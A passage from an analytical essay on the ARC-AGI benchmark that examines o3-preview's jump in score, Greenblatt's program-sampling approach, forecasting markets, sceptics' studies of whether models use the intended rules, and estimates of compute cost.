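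If the gain is spread evenly, each tenfold increase in scale brought about two points, and a pretrained model would need some 30 more tenfold increases to match o3-preview's 75.7%. No one could build such a model. An S-shaped curve gives a much lower estimate. The step from GPT-4o's 5% to GPT-4.5's 10% roughly doubled the odds of solving a puzzle, and if every further step of that size did the same, four or five more would be enough. Both estimates rest on a handful of solved puzzles, so neither is reliable. But even by the second, o3-preview reached its score in December 2024 several generations sooner than pretraining alone would have. Chollet was right that a bigger GPT-4 would not have reached that score then, but the scores can't prove that one never would.

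DeepSeek's R1-Zero looks like an even better test because it is the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3 with only reinforcement learning added. In ARC Prize's analysis, Knoop contrasted the scores of R1-Zero and R1 with GPT-4o's 5%, which he called the pinnacle of years of scaling.

These scores are weak support. GPT-4o is a different company's model. Comparing R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3 would isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but Knoop gives that comparison only for AIME, a mathematics competition, where the score rose from about 40% to 71%. On ARC, R1-Zero scored 14%, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning training of this kind. R1-Zero scored four points above GPT-4.5, but if both scores come from sets of 100 puzzles, the standard error of the difference is about 4.6 points. R1-Zero's score therefore does not show that a reasoning model beats a well-made ordinary one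 on ARC.

The evidence from o1 is better because Knoop's analysis also gives the average number of tokens o1 used per puzzle at each level of effort.

| o1 setting | Tokens per puzzle | Semi-private score |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 7,000 | 20.5% |
| Medium effort | 13,000 | 31% |
| High effort | 22,000 | 35% |

All three rows had the same pretraining, so pretraining cannot explain the differences between them. The model did better when it reasoned for longer, as one would expect if the chain of thought itself improves its answers. At high effort, o1 was 25 points ahead of GPT-4.5, more than four times the standard error.

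Results from some very small networks also support the creators' view. ARC Prize (2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million weights that improves its answer in repeated passes and scores 45% on ARC-AGI-1. CompressARC has only 76,000 weights and no pretraining, and trains from scratch on each puzzle for about 20 minutes. It scores 20%, twice as much as GPT-4.5. Both networks can only solve grid puzzles, so their scores are not evidence of general ability, but they do show that size was not what held language models back on this benchmark.

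The evidence does not support Chollet's narrower prediction about which new method would succeed. In June 2024 he told Patel that the outer structure of the solution would be a program search, with neural networks suggesting where to look. Instead, o3 was a neural network that searched, if it can be called searching, in the text it generated.

### "It is still a language model"

One objection is that o3-preview was not a new kind of system. It predicted the next token with fixed weights, like any other language model. Chollet had told Patel that such a network could manage only local generalization, and that going further meant moving "to a different type of model". In December he wrote that o3 proved "architecture is everything", but there is no sign that OpenAI had changed the network's architecture. OpenAI had changed the training and how much computation the model used before answering.

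Chollet replies that the comparison should be between how whole systems handle a puzzle, not between their networks. GPT-4o answers almost at once, using what it has stored. o3 first writes a chain of thought, which Chollet regards as a new program that the model assembles for that puzzle and then carries out. *ARC-AGI-2*, by Chollet and colleagues, uses the term "test-time adaptation" for any method by which a model adjusts to a task while solving it, including chains of thought, searches for programs in code, and further training on the puzzle's examples. By this definition, o3 and MindsAI's contest entry both use test-time adaptation, while GPT-4o on its own does not.

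The reply is reasonable but limited. Its distinction matches a real difference in scores, and Chollet was already making it before o3's score. In June 2024 he complained to Patel that language models were frozen when they answered and did not adapt to the task. A model's weights also stay frozen during a chain of thought, but each step changes the text it is working from.

But accepting this reply means giving up most of Chollet's side of the June argument. Patel had said that optimists about language models expected developers to take a large pretrained model and use reinforcement learning to reward chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers. The optimists thought this was fairly straightforward and would take a couple of years. Chollet answered that it was "the very hard and unobvious part". Both sides already agreed that scaling alone would not be enough, but they disagreed about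 how hard the missing piece would be. The optimists were right about that, since OpenAI released o1-preview three months later, and o3-preview passed 85% three months after that.

The creators' views have since changed somewhat. In December 2025, Knoop wrote for ARC Prize that reasoning systems were as important an invention as language models, and that they had shown "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to handle new problems. But he added that, unlike people, they reason well only in fields their pretraining has covered. In 2025, in the abstract of a talk called *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet still held that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization".

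The benchmark's creators continued to draw conclusions from low scores. In June 2025, after reasoning models from every major lab had failed almost completely on ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize declared that it could "very confidently say" that AGI still needed new ideas. By December, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6% on that benchmark, and a system Poetiq had built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 54%. Knoop now thought that accuracy on puzzles of this format depended mainly on engineering, and that new ideas were needed to solve them cheaply.

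## Those who expected ARC to fall, and what other forecasters said

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, did not believe that progress had stalled, and he supported his view with his own result on the puzzles. About a week after the ARC Prize launch in June 2024, he reported in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024) that GPT-4o, with the help of his software, had solved half of a sample of public evaluation puzzles. He had started the work a few days before Patel recorded the interview with Chollet, and it took six days and cost about $40,000 in OpenAI charges. Melanie Mitchell wrote in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* that his announcement "shocked many people working on ARC".

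### Eight thousand programs per puzzle

Greenblatt showed GPT-4o each puzzle as an image and in several text versions. One listed each cell's colour and chessboard-style coordinate. Another listed the connected shapes, and a third listed the cells that changed when the input and output grids had the same size. The prompt was about 30,000 tokens long, mostly handwritten examples of step-by-step reasoning from the grids to a rule and from the rule to a Python program.

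GPT-4o then wrote about 5,000 programs per puzzle, and the system ran each one on the example pairs. It picked the 12 programs whose outputs had the fewest wrong cells, showed GPT-4o each one's actual and expected outputs, and collected about 3,000 attempted repairs. It took the programs that fitted all the examples, ran them on the test input, and submitted the three most common outputs. This scored 50%, or 48% with only two answers allowed.

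Greenblatt also scored cruder versions of the system on the same 100 puzzles.

| Version | Programs per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest prompt | 1,024 | 25% |
| Best prompt | 1,024 | 30% |
| Best prompt | 2,048 | 34% |
| Four prompts combined | 5,120 | 37% |
| Four prompts combined, plus repairs | about 8,200 | 50% |

Repairs solved about a fifth of the puzzles that were still unsolved, adding the last 13 points. Greenblatt estimated that the simplest prompt without repairs would have needed 1.5 million programs per puzzle to reach 50%. Six days of engineering therefore had the same effect as sampling about 180 times as many programs.

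With 100 puzzles, the standard error is 5 points, so the 50% may have been a little lucky. ARC Prize later verified 42% on the public evaluation set and 43% on the semi-private set. ARC Prize lists 2,048 programs per puzzle for that entry, so less sampling may explain some of the drop. The similar scores on the two sets also settled several readers' worry that GPT-4o had seen the public puzzles and their answers during pretraining, since memorised answers would have helped only on the public set.

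The title's claim of "SoTA" (state of the art) held up less well. Greenblatt had compared his 50% with the previous record of 34%, which was a score on the private set. A commenter pointed out that the system that set that record had scored 52% on the public evaluation set, and Greenblatt endorsed the correction.

### Three points per doubling

Greenblatt plotted the score against the number of programs on a logarithmic scale and found a nearly straight line. Each doubling of the programs added about 3 percentage points.

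A simple explanation of the line is that GPT-4o has some chance *p* of writing a correct program for a given puzzle in one attempt. With *k* attempts, it will probably succeed if *k* is larger than 1/*p*. Doubling *k* therefore adds puzzles with *p* down to half the previous threshold, and a steady gain of 3 points per doubling means that about 3% of the puzzles lie in each halving of *p*. If so, a model ten times as likely to write the right program for every puzzle would gain about 10 points with no extra sampling, since a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings. But this explanation assumes that GPT-4o had some chance on every puzzle it failed, and 8,000 attempts cannot show that.

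Greenblatt calculated that his method would need about 2 million programs per puzzle to reach 70% if repairs kept fixing a fifth of the failures, an assumption he called dubious. The same arithmetic gives about 110 million programs for 85%, in line with ARC Prize's estimate. Greenblatt expected the steady rise in score with each doubling of programs to break down within ten more doublings, well before 110 million.

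So the fit itself gave no reason to expect 85% soon. Greenblatt was optimistic more because he expected later models to improve on GPT-4o's weaknesses, none of which was a failure to find a puzzle's rule. GPT-4o could not read the colours from an image of a grid larger than 12 by 12 cells, and it did badly even at 8 by 8. Its programs were full of off-by-one errors. Its answers got worse once the prompt passed 32,000 to 40,000 tokens, which limited how many worked examples he could include.

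Greenblatt also used the result to argue against Chollet's account of language models as stores of fixed programs. He argued that three claims cannot all be true: that scoring 50% on ARC takes at least a little learning on each puzzle, that choosing among some 6,000 programs is not learning, and that language models never learn while they answer. He rejected the third, because 6,000 random Python programs would solve nothing and GPT-4o's guesses must already have been close. Chollet could reject the second instead. In a passage that one commenter quoted, Chollet used the term "program synthesis" for any system that writes many programs and checks them by running them, with the language model supplying the intuition.

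The point can be made without taking sides on what "learning" means, though a partisan would think Greenblatt has the better argument.

Running a program on the examples only shows whether it fits them, so GPT-4o itself must have written a working program for half of the puzzles, though sometimes only once in thousands of attempts. This ability is weak, but a store of fixed programs does not easily explain it.

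Another commenter said that a high score from a model that simply took the puzzle as a prompt and returned the grid would refute the view that ARC needs a hybrid of language model and code. Six months later, o3-preview scored high in roughly that way.

### Patel's case against Chollet

Patel told Chollet that he was playing devil's advocate, and he gave no date or probability. His best argument was that scores on other benchmarks, such as MMLU (general knowledge) and MATH, had risen slowly as models grew and then rose quickly to the top. He suggested that a small model might solve a given problem once in a thousand attempts, a larger one once in a hundred, and a still larger one once in ten, after which the score soon saturates. This rise in *p* also explains Greenblatt's line. Chollet answered that it was an empirical question. OpenAI's later scores on the semi-private set, 5%, 18%, 35%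 and 75.7%, follow the pattern Patel described.

Patel's other arguments held up less well. He pointed out that Jack Cole had reached about 35% with a model of only 240 million weights, about a thousandth the size of the leading models. Chollet replied that Cole's model scored only 1 or 2% without test-time training, so its score was little evidence of what size alone could achieve. Patel also suggested that models trained on images as well as text might soon do much better, but GPT-4o already accepted images and misread the grids. Some machine learning researchers he had dinner with were sure that a language model could solve an ARC puzzle, so they gave ChatGPT a screenshot of one, and it failed.

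Knoop's rule of thumb in the same interview was "the longer it takes, the longer it takes". He was extrapolating from ARC's own history, and Patel from the history of other benchmarks.

### Greenblatt's five forecasts

Greenblatt gave probabilities for his expectations, which makes them easier to check. He used "typical worker" to mean an average person on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. All the scores are for the public evaluation set.

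| Probability | Forecast | Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Beats the typical worker | Three top engineers fine-tune GPT-4o for a year with $10 million of compute, at under $100 per puzzle | o3-preview did it in six months, but not under these conditions |
| 35% | Reaches 85% | The same | o3-preview scored 82.8% within the cost limit and 91.5% above it |
| 60% | Beats the typical worker | Greenblatt's own method, on a next-generation model that sees much better | Nobody appears to have run this test |
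| 30% | Reaches 85% | The same | Nobody appears to have run this test |
| 80% | Next-generation models substantially advance ARC scores | None | True, if reasoning models count |

Greenblatt had guessed that the typical worker would score about 70%. LeGris and colleagues later measured 64.2% in three attempts, which o3-preview comfortably exceeded. After the announcement, Greenblatt estimated that o3-preview's smaller setting cost about $20 per puzzle and argued that OpenAI had probably spent much less than his imagined budget on ARC specifically. That is plausible, but o3-preview also drew on a general programme of reinforcement learning that may have cost far more than $10 million, and OpenAI did not say at the time whether the model had started from GPT-4o. The result broadly supports the 70% forecast but does not strictly resolve it.

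The outcome forecast at 35% came very close to happening. At Greenblatt's price, $100 would have bought about 30 samples per puzzle. ARC Prize did not report a score for that setting, and it could have fallen on either side of 85%. Greenblatt wrote that he should probably have given a higher probability.

The untested forecasts depended on people still needing Greenblatt's method. The most similar system in 2024, Jeremy Berman's, ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not the next-generation model Greenblatt had in mind. His idea lasted, though, and ARC Prize called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop", after systems that improve an answer in repeated rounds, much as his repairs did.

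Whether the 80% forecast came true depends on the meaning of "next generation". GPT-4.5 scored about 10%, which is hardly a substantial advance, but the released o3 reached 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort. At high effort it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize warned that the ones it answered were probably easier. Greenblatt had also predicted that ARC would be one more benchmark that "just gets solved by scale", which the scores do not support if scale means pretraining.

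### What the forecasting sites recorded

Few people publicly forecast ARC scores before o3, and the most active forecasting questions were about the ARC Prize contest, whose rules excluded o3.

The largest market was on Manifold, where people bet play money and the price of a bet serves as a probability. Its question, *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?*, required a score of 85% on the private set. On 16 December 2024, four days before the o3 announcement, the probability stood at 49%, with 202 traders. One trader who had bet on success explained that the tasks seemed easy, companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and beating ARC now carried status.

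The probability later fell. A question that appears to be the same one, with "v1, 2024 dataset" added to its title, stood at 29% on Manifold in March 2025 and at 12% later that year. The organisers had moved the 2025 contest to ARC-AGI-2, so there was little reason to run a new system on the old private puzzles. The fall was not a judgement on o3, which could not enter the contest.

Greenblatt's Manifold market, *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*, allowed commercial models but limited the running cost to roughly $10,000. After the o3 announcement, a commenter suggested to Greenblatt that o3-preview did not count for 2024, because it had passed 85% at a cost well over the limit, and the market resolved "no" for that year. One trader who had bought too quickly on the news wrote that they had been punished for not reading the fine print. By mid-2025 the price for success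 before 2026 was 91%, and later in the year it fell to 82%. Its price before the o3 announcement is not on record.

Metaculus collects probabilities without betting. Its question *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) opened on 24 July 2024 and resolved on the day o3 was announced. The median forecast was July 2026, and the middle half ran from June 2025 to March 2028. That puts o3 about a year and a half ahead of the median, but only four people had answered. A second question, *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* (2024), opened that October and has an estimate of June 2026 from 19 forecasters. Metaculus doesn't date that estimate, so it isn't evidence of what people expected before o3.

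Forecasters on Good Judgment Open watched the contest closely but still misjudged the winning score. *What will be the level of accuracy achieved* (2024) asked for the first prize winner's score. By the close in November, its 45 participants gave a 94% probability to a score between 55% and 70%, and 1% to a score of 85% or more. The winning score was between 40% and 55%, because the prize went to the ARChitects and not to MindsAI. The forecasters had probably read the leaderboard correctly but missed the rule that winners had to publish their code.

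Some forecasting questions concerned the method. In October 2024, the eight forecasters on Metaculus' *Will conventional pre-LLM GOFAI* (2024) gave a 58% chance that the top contest entry would include older techniques such as tree search or symbolic logic. The question resolved "no". Traders on Manifold's *Will GPT4/Opus report >50% score on ARC in 2024?*, which stood at 28% at one point, argued at length over whether to credit Greenblatt's result to GPT-4 or to his script.

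The Manifold question *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by an LLM?* is relevant to the dispute over whether o3 was still a language model. Its creator wanted to cover the kind of model that sceptics such as Chollet had in mind. The creator ruled out heavy computation after training, such as tree search, but allowed sampling and chains of thought, and accepted advanced training methods when a trader asked about them. A single sample from o3-preview would seem to fit that definition, though 1,024 samples per puzzle might not.

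### The signs by autumn 2024

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 with a chart of o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, against test-time compute. Accuracy rose linearly as compute grew exponentially. ARC Prize immediately noticed that Greenblatt had found the same pattern on ARC. It concluded that any brute-force search produces such a curve and that following it to 85% on ARC would be impractical.

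That reasoning depended on the line staying fixed. Greenblatt's own results showed that better prompts and repairs could raise the score at the same number of samples, and training could do the same. ARC Prize called it notable that OpenAI was also scaling up the training of chains of thought, but held that "the big new story is test-time scaling". The extra training turned out to matter a great deal, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much was under way.

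o1-preview's score of 18% on ARC by direct prompting was an ambiguous sign of progress. It was more than three times GPT-4o's 5%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 14% without o1-preview's reasoning training. On the 400 public evaluation puzzles, o1-preview scored 21.2% and Claude 21%. o1-preview also took 4.2 minutes per puzzle, against Claude's 0.3.

The forecast depends on which earlier model o1-preview is compared with. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to o1-preview in September, the odds of solving a puzzle rose about fourfold, and two more increases of that size would have raised the score to about 79% by May 2025. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June to o1-preview, the odds rose by only about a third, and at that rate the score would have reached 80% in early 2027. In September, choosing GPT-4o as the starting point was one reasonable guess among several. After o3, it was clearly the better choice,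 since OpenAI made both GPT-4o and o1-preview, and o1-preview was its first attempt at a new kind of training.

The contest gave a clearer signal. The top score rose from 33% to 55.5% in the five months between launch and close, a pace that would have reached 85% around the end of May 2025. Most of this progress came from test-time training on small models, a different method from OpenAI's, so it was not evidence that a commercial model was about to overtake the contest entries. But it showed that scores improved once enough people worked on the puzzles, and the even odds on Manifold in December suggest that traders had recognized this.

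By autumn 2024 it was therefore reasonable to expect a jump during 2025, as some people did, but not a jump that December by a model with a plain prompt. Two days before the o3 announcement, ARC Prize was still presenting Berman's 53.6% as the best verified result on its secondary leaderboard. Greenblatt later wrote that he had lost some of his play money because he had not expected OpenAI to make a specific attempt on ARC.

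## The sceptics' view: a high ARC score need not show abstract reasoning

Several researchers accepted o3-preview's score but doubted that it showed abstract reasoning, the ability to find a general idea in a few examples and apply it elsewhere. Some thought the puzzles can be solved by methods that would fail on most real problems. Others pointed out that a correct grid does not show which rule the model used to produce it.

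### Known operations and checkable rules

Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, made the most developed case against the benchmark itself. Both worked at Lab42, a Swiss institute that had hosted the ARC contests of 2022 and 2023. They define an agent as more intelligent if it can reach more diverse goals in more diverse worlds, more efficiently and with less knowledge. They object that ARC's puzzles look diverse but are all one kind of problem. Every rule combines operations from a small set, such as mirroring a grid or recolouring an object. Each test input also has exactly one right output, so a solver can check a rule against the example pairs before submitting an answer.

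This makes the puzzles easier than most problems in two ways. A solver never has to work out how to frame the problem, which is often the hard part, because the task is always to find the simplest combination of known operations. It can also try as many combinations as its computing power allows. In most of life, wrong attempts have consequences. Pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and a driver can't try out a manoeuvre before making it. A robot can practise in simulation, but only if its builders know its surroundings well enough to simulate them. Pfister and Jud conclude that o3 owed its score to knowledge and computing power, and that "massive trialling" of this kind cannot lead to AGI.

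The sceptics are largely right about the puzzles, since the 2020 contest entries, most of them brute-force searches, had together solved nearly half of the private set. Their case about o3-preview is weaker. Their evidence that it tried solutions on a massive scale is Chollet's guess that it searched through chains of thought, and the token counts do not support that guess. o3-preview also wrote its rules in ordinary language, so it had no program to run on the examples. It could go through the example grids in its chain of thought, but that is slower and less reliable than running code.

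In the smaller setting, o3-preview generated about 336,000 tokens per puzzle across six samples. Even if proposing and checking a rule took only 500 tokens, it would have tried fewer than 700 rules per puzzle. Greenblatt's system checked thousands per puzzle and scored 43%. "Massive trialling" is therefore a poor description of how o3-preview reached 75.7%, though it better fits the 1,024 samples that added the last 12 points.

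In *Diverse Inference and Verification for Advanced Reasoning*, Drori, Longhitano and colleagues (2025) combined many models and methods, used code to check candidate rules against the examples, and solved nine of the 34 puzzles (26.5%) that o3-preview failed in its larger run. Nine is a generous figure, because they counted a puzzle as solved if any one method solved it, and the answers were public. But if o3-preview had already been checking candidate rules in this way on a huge scale, there should have been few puzzles left for them to solve.

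Pfister and Jud proposed replacing ARC with a set of randomly generated worlds, such as a simulated Mars where a robot has to build a shelter, or a gas planet in a four-dimensional universe. They only outlined this benchmark. ARC-AGI-3, whose games have no stated rules, later took a partly similar approach.

### What nobody outside OpenAI could check

Melanie Mitchell wrote in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* that "we don't know" how o3 solved the puzzles. An article on the South African site Stuff likewise said that "Almost everything about o3 remains unknown". It suggested that OpenAI might have trained a guide, specialised to this test, for ranking chains of thought, in which case the underlying language model might be little better than earlier ones.

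Later publications by OpenAI and DeepSeek make a special guide of that kind unlikely. But Mitchell's main concern was which rule the model used on a given puzzle, and knowing how a company trained it does not settle that. She first called o3's method brute force, then withdrew the term because the model generates its chains of thought intelligently, and settled on "heuristic search". As a comparison, she cited a DeepMind network that had learned to play the video game Breakout very well. When researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels, the network played dramatically worse, so it had apparently never learned what a paddle was.

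Mitchell proposed testing o3 on variations of the same puzzles and on the same concepts in other settings. Outside researchers could run such tests only on o3-preview's successors.

### The rules behind the right answers

Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Mitchell, ran the most thorough test in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025). They used ConceptARC, a 2023 set of puzzles in the ARC format. Each puzzle is built around one of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". The set has ten puzzles per concept and three test grids per puzzle, for a total of 480 test grids.

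The team tested the released o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models received the puzzles as rows of digits or as images, with or without the ability to write and run Python code. o3 ran at low and medium reasoning effort, and the other two ran at a setting meant to match medium. Each model had one attempt per test grid and had to state its rule in words along with its answer. The human results used for comparison came from an earlier online study in which participants saw the puzzles as pictures.

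| Solver | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, low effort | 68.3% | 67.9% | 6.7% | 18.1% |
| o3, medium effort | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | – | – | 73% | – |

o3 at medium effort scored slightly higher than the average person when the tasks were presented as text. All three models did very badly when the tasks were presented as images, partly because they got the size of the grids wrong. Python helped o3 with the images, probably because o3 could use image-processing code to read them.

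The researchers then sorted the stated rules by hand into intended rules, unintended rules that fitted all the examples, and wrong rules that did not. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples, but the colour numbers are arbitrary labels, and it gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

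The next table shows the rules behind the correct answers only, for text with Python at medium effort.

| Solver | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits | Wrong rule | Could not be classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The human figure is a little low because many people's rules were missing or unclear. Excluding those answers raises it to 9%, still only a third of o3's figure. The gap would close only if nearly all the unclear rules were also unintended or wrong, which seems unlikely.

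When o3's rule fitted the examples, it led to a correct grid in 264 of 275 cases (96%) if it was the intended rule, and in 76 of 137 cases (55%) if it was an unintended shortcut. Hidden test grids therefore catch shortcuts only about half the time. If only correct answers with the intended rule count, o3's score falls from 76% to 55%. People's score falls from 73% to between 54% and 67%, depending on how the unclear rules are counted, so o3 no longer has a clear lead.

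These figures assume that the model used the rule it stated. The researchers found that rule and grid matched in more than 90% of cases, which supports that assumption, but the model could still have produced the rule afterwards. Classifying the rules also took judgement, though four team members who independently classified a sample of 192 agreed 85% of the time on average.

People tended to describe objects and shapes, while the models more often wrote about cells, rows and values. o3 scored higher than people at counting (80% against 61%) but much lower at cleaning up noisy pictures (47% against 89%), where the solver has to copy out most of the grid exactly. In puzzles about shapes stacked in three dimensions, 71% of the models' rules that fit the examples were unintended. Claude, for example, picked out the bottom shape in a stack by how thinly its cells were spread.

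When the tasks are given as images, the score understates the models' ability. o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the test grids but produced a correct answer for only 29%.

People saw pictures and the models saw digits, which weakens the comparison. People given rows of digits might have found the same numerical shortcuts. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this, but reply that other researchers had used high scores on the same digit format to claim that models reason as people do.

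In a smaller experiment, they replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&" and gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1. Its scores in two runs fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%, although the puzzles were otherwise identical. They attributed the drop to training on puzzles in the digit format. Unfamiliar notation may also be harder to read, but either way about 14 points of the score depended on an arbitrary choice of characters.

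### Using one rule in five ways

*PotARCin*, from Mitchell's group, added five tests for each of the 400 puzzles in the public training set. A model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether five new input-output pairs followed it, invent a pair of its own, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. Five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the ordinary way but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58%. On 50 newly written puzzles, they passed all five on 1% to 8%.

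Those large drops are partly to be expected, because a solver that must succeed five times will always score lower than one that must succeed once. No group of people has taken the five tests, so nobody knows how far a typical person's score would fall. The change in the order of the models is more telling. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest ordinary score, 63%, against 73% for MiniMax M2.5, yet it passed all five tests on 39% of puzzles, against 21% for MiniMax M2.5. The ordinary ARC score is therefore an unreliable guide to which model can do more with a rule it has found.

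### The puzzles o3-preview failed

o3-preview's wrong answers offer more direct evidence about the model than tests of its successors. ARC Prize asked readers to explain the roughly 9% of public evaluation puzzles that it failed in its larger run, and to use more than simple statistics such as grid size.

In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, the AI researcher Mikel Bober-Irizar found that puzzle size, measured by the total number of cells in the example grids, explained a good deal of how well models did. Models before o3 solved many of the smallest puzzles but struggled above 512 cells, while o3-preview coped with up to about 4,096. Most ARC puzzles have around 1,024 cells, so a model whose limit rises past that number will suddenly solve most of the benchmark, even if it has become only a little better at finding rules.

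In data from LeGris and colleagues, people found some puzzles hard and others easy regardless of size. o3-preview beat the average online worker on small puzzles but did worse on the largest.

The text format is a likely reason. A language model reads a grid row by row, so two cells that touch vertically can be 60 tokens apart. An answer can run to 1,800 tokens, and a single error makes it wrong. In several failures, o3-preview clearly used the right approach but skipped a row or produced a grid of the wrong size. Its successor's trouble cleaning up noisy pictures in ConceptARC fits the same explanation.

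Bober-Irizar tested the idea on o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, by doubling every row and column of puzzles it had solved. This quadruples the number of cells but leaves the rule essentially the same. o1-mini solved only 8 of 39 enlarged puzzles. When he had re-run 57 puzzles that o1-mini had solved before, it solved 39 of them again. At that rate, it should have solved about 27 of the enlarged puzzles if size made no difference, so luck alone can't explain the result. He had no access to o3, so the experiment does not show how much size mattered for o3-preview.

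Other evidence on size is mixed. *BDH-CQ* (2026), which tested a recurrent model of a different design, also found that grid size was the best single surface predictor of success on the public evaluation set, but it was a weak one, with a pseudo-R² of 0.07 (0 means that a predictor explains nothing). ARC Prize found that the released o3's longer answers were more often wrong, which could be because the rules were harder or the grids bigger.

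If Bober-Irizar is right, the benchmark understated the reasoning of earlier models and overstated o3-preview's improvement. That weakens the sceptics' case in one respect, because some failures would have come from models that found the rule but made mistakes copying out the grid. It also counts against Chollet's reading of the flat years, because some of the low scores would reflect trouble with long rows of digits rather than an inability to adapt.

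### A real gain without human-like reasoning

Solving the puzzles in an unhuman way can still be an achievement. One reader told Bober-Irizar that the results clearly showed that o3-style models do not solve ARC as people do, and that this made their success "even more impressive". *Beating ARC the hard way* (2024) notes that a pure language model has to solve the puzzles without the visual clues that make them easy for people. Beger and colleagues agree that unhuman reasoning is sometimes what we want, such as when a system looks for new patterns in protein sequences. They object to it where people need to understand a system's reasons or rely on it to generalise as a person would.

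The sceptics' own data support the view that the gain was real. GPT-4o solved 14.6% of the ConceptARC test grids as text without Python. Under the same conditions, the released o3 at medium effort gave a correct answer with the intended rule on about 53%. Even if GPT-4o had used the intended rule for every correct answer, o3 would have solved more than three times as many grids that way.

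## How much of the jump was compute

Even in its smaller run, o3-preview used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle, 15 times as many as o1 at high effort, so some of its lead may come from more compute rather than a better model. ARC Prize denied in its announcement that brute-force compute was the whole explanation. But Chollet and colleagues point out that a system that searches can always score higher with more compute, so a score reflects both the approach and the compute used.

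### Three prices for one test

OpenAI never set a price for o3-preview or disclosed what the runs cost, so ARC Prize estimated the cost by multiplying the token counts by the price of another OpenAI model. It has twice changed which model's price it uses.

In December 2024, ARC Prize put the cost of the smaller run on the 400 public evaluation puzzles at $6,677. That run used 111 million tokens, or $60 per million, the same price as o1. ARC Prize gave no cost for the larger runs but said they used about 172 times as much compute. Pfister and Jud put the larger semi-private run at about $346,000, which is 172 times the cost of the smaller semi-private run.

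According to Toby Ord (2025), a senior researcher at Oxford University, ARC Prize raised its assumed price for o3-preview tenfold in March 2025 after finding that OpenAI charged that much for o1-pro, a weaker model. Sherwood News reported the resulting estimate in *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle*. In December 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens.

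| Date of estimate | Model whose price ARC Prize used | Price per million tokens | Cost per puzzle, 6 samples | Cost per puzzle, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| March 2025 | o1-pro | $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| December 2025 | o3-pro | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

These costs are for the semi-private set, and anyone can recalculate them from the set's token counts, 33.5 million and 5.7 billion. ARC Prize rounds $26.80 down to $26 in its table.

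One row of that table still appears to use the o1-pro price. It lists the smaller run on the public set at $66,772, or $167 per puzzle, which is about $600 per million tokens. At $80 per million tokens, the run would cost $8,880, or $22 per puzzle. As the table stands, a public puzzle looks six times as expensive as a semi-private one, although it took fewer tokens.

The o1-pro price is probably the worst of the three for estimating what o3-preview cost to run. The o1-pro model reportedly generates several answers in parallel, and if OpenAI charges customers for only one of them, the price per token has to cover the others too. The token counts for o3-preview already include every sample, so multiplying them by the o1-pro price would count the parallel work twice. The same may be true of o3-pro, but its price is close to o1's, so it matters less. The smaller run therefore seems most likely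 to have cost $20 to $27 per puzzle, though what OpenAI itself spent on computation could have been quite different.

### In and out of the $10,000 limit

ARC Prize's secondary leaderboard allowed entries to spend up to $10,000. At o1's price, the smaller run on the semi-private set cost $2,010, and ARC Prize gave o3-preview first place. At the o1-pro price, the same run cost $20,100, twice the limit. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, from June 2025, still listed o3-preview at the top of its table, at $200 per puzzle. At the o3-pro price, the run costs $2,680, which is under the limit.

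Even that depends on which puzzles the limit covers. If it also covers the public set, the two smaller runs together cost about $8,700 at o1's price but about $11,600 at o3-pro's, which is slightly over the limit.

The larger run cost at least $342,000 at any of the three prices, but it stayed on the leaderboard chart until ARC Prize raised its estimate in March 2025. ARC Prize then added a note, quoted by Sherwood News, limiting the chart to systems that "required less than $10,000 to run". Ord took this to mean $10,000 per puzzle. That would explain the timing, since the estimate for the larger run had just risen from $3,420 to $34,200 per puzzle. It would also allow the run back on the chart at the current $4,560. But the wording fits a limit on the whole run better, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* still uses it.

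### Ord's objection

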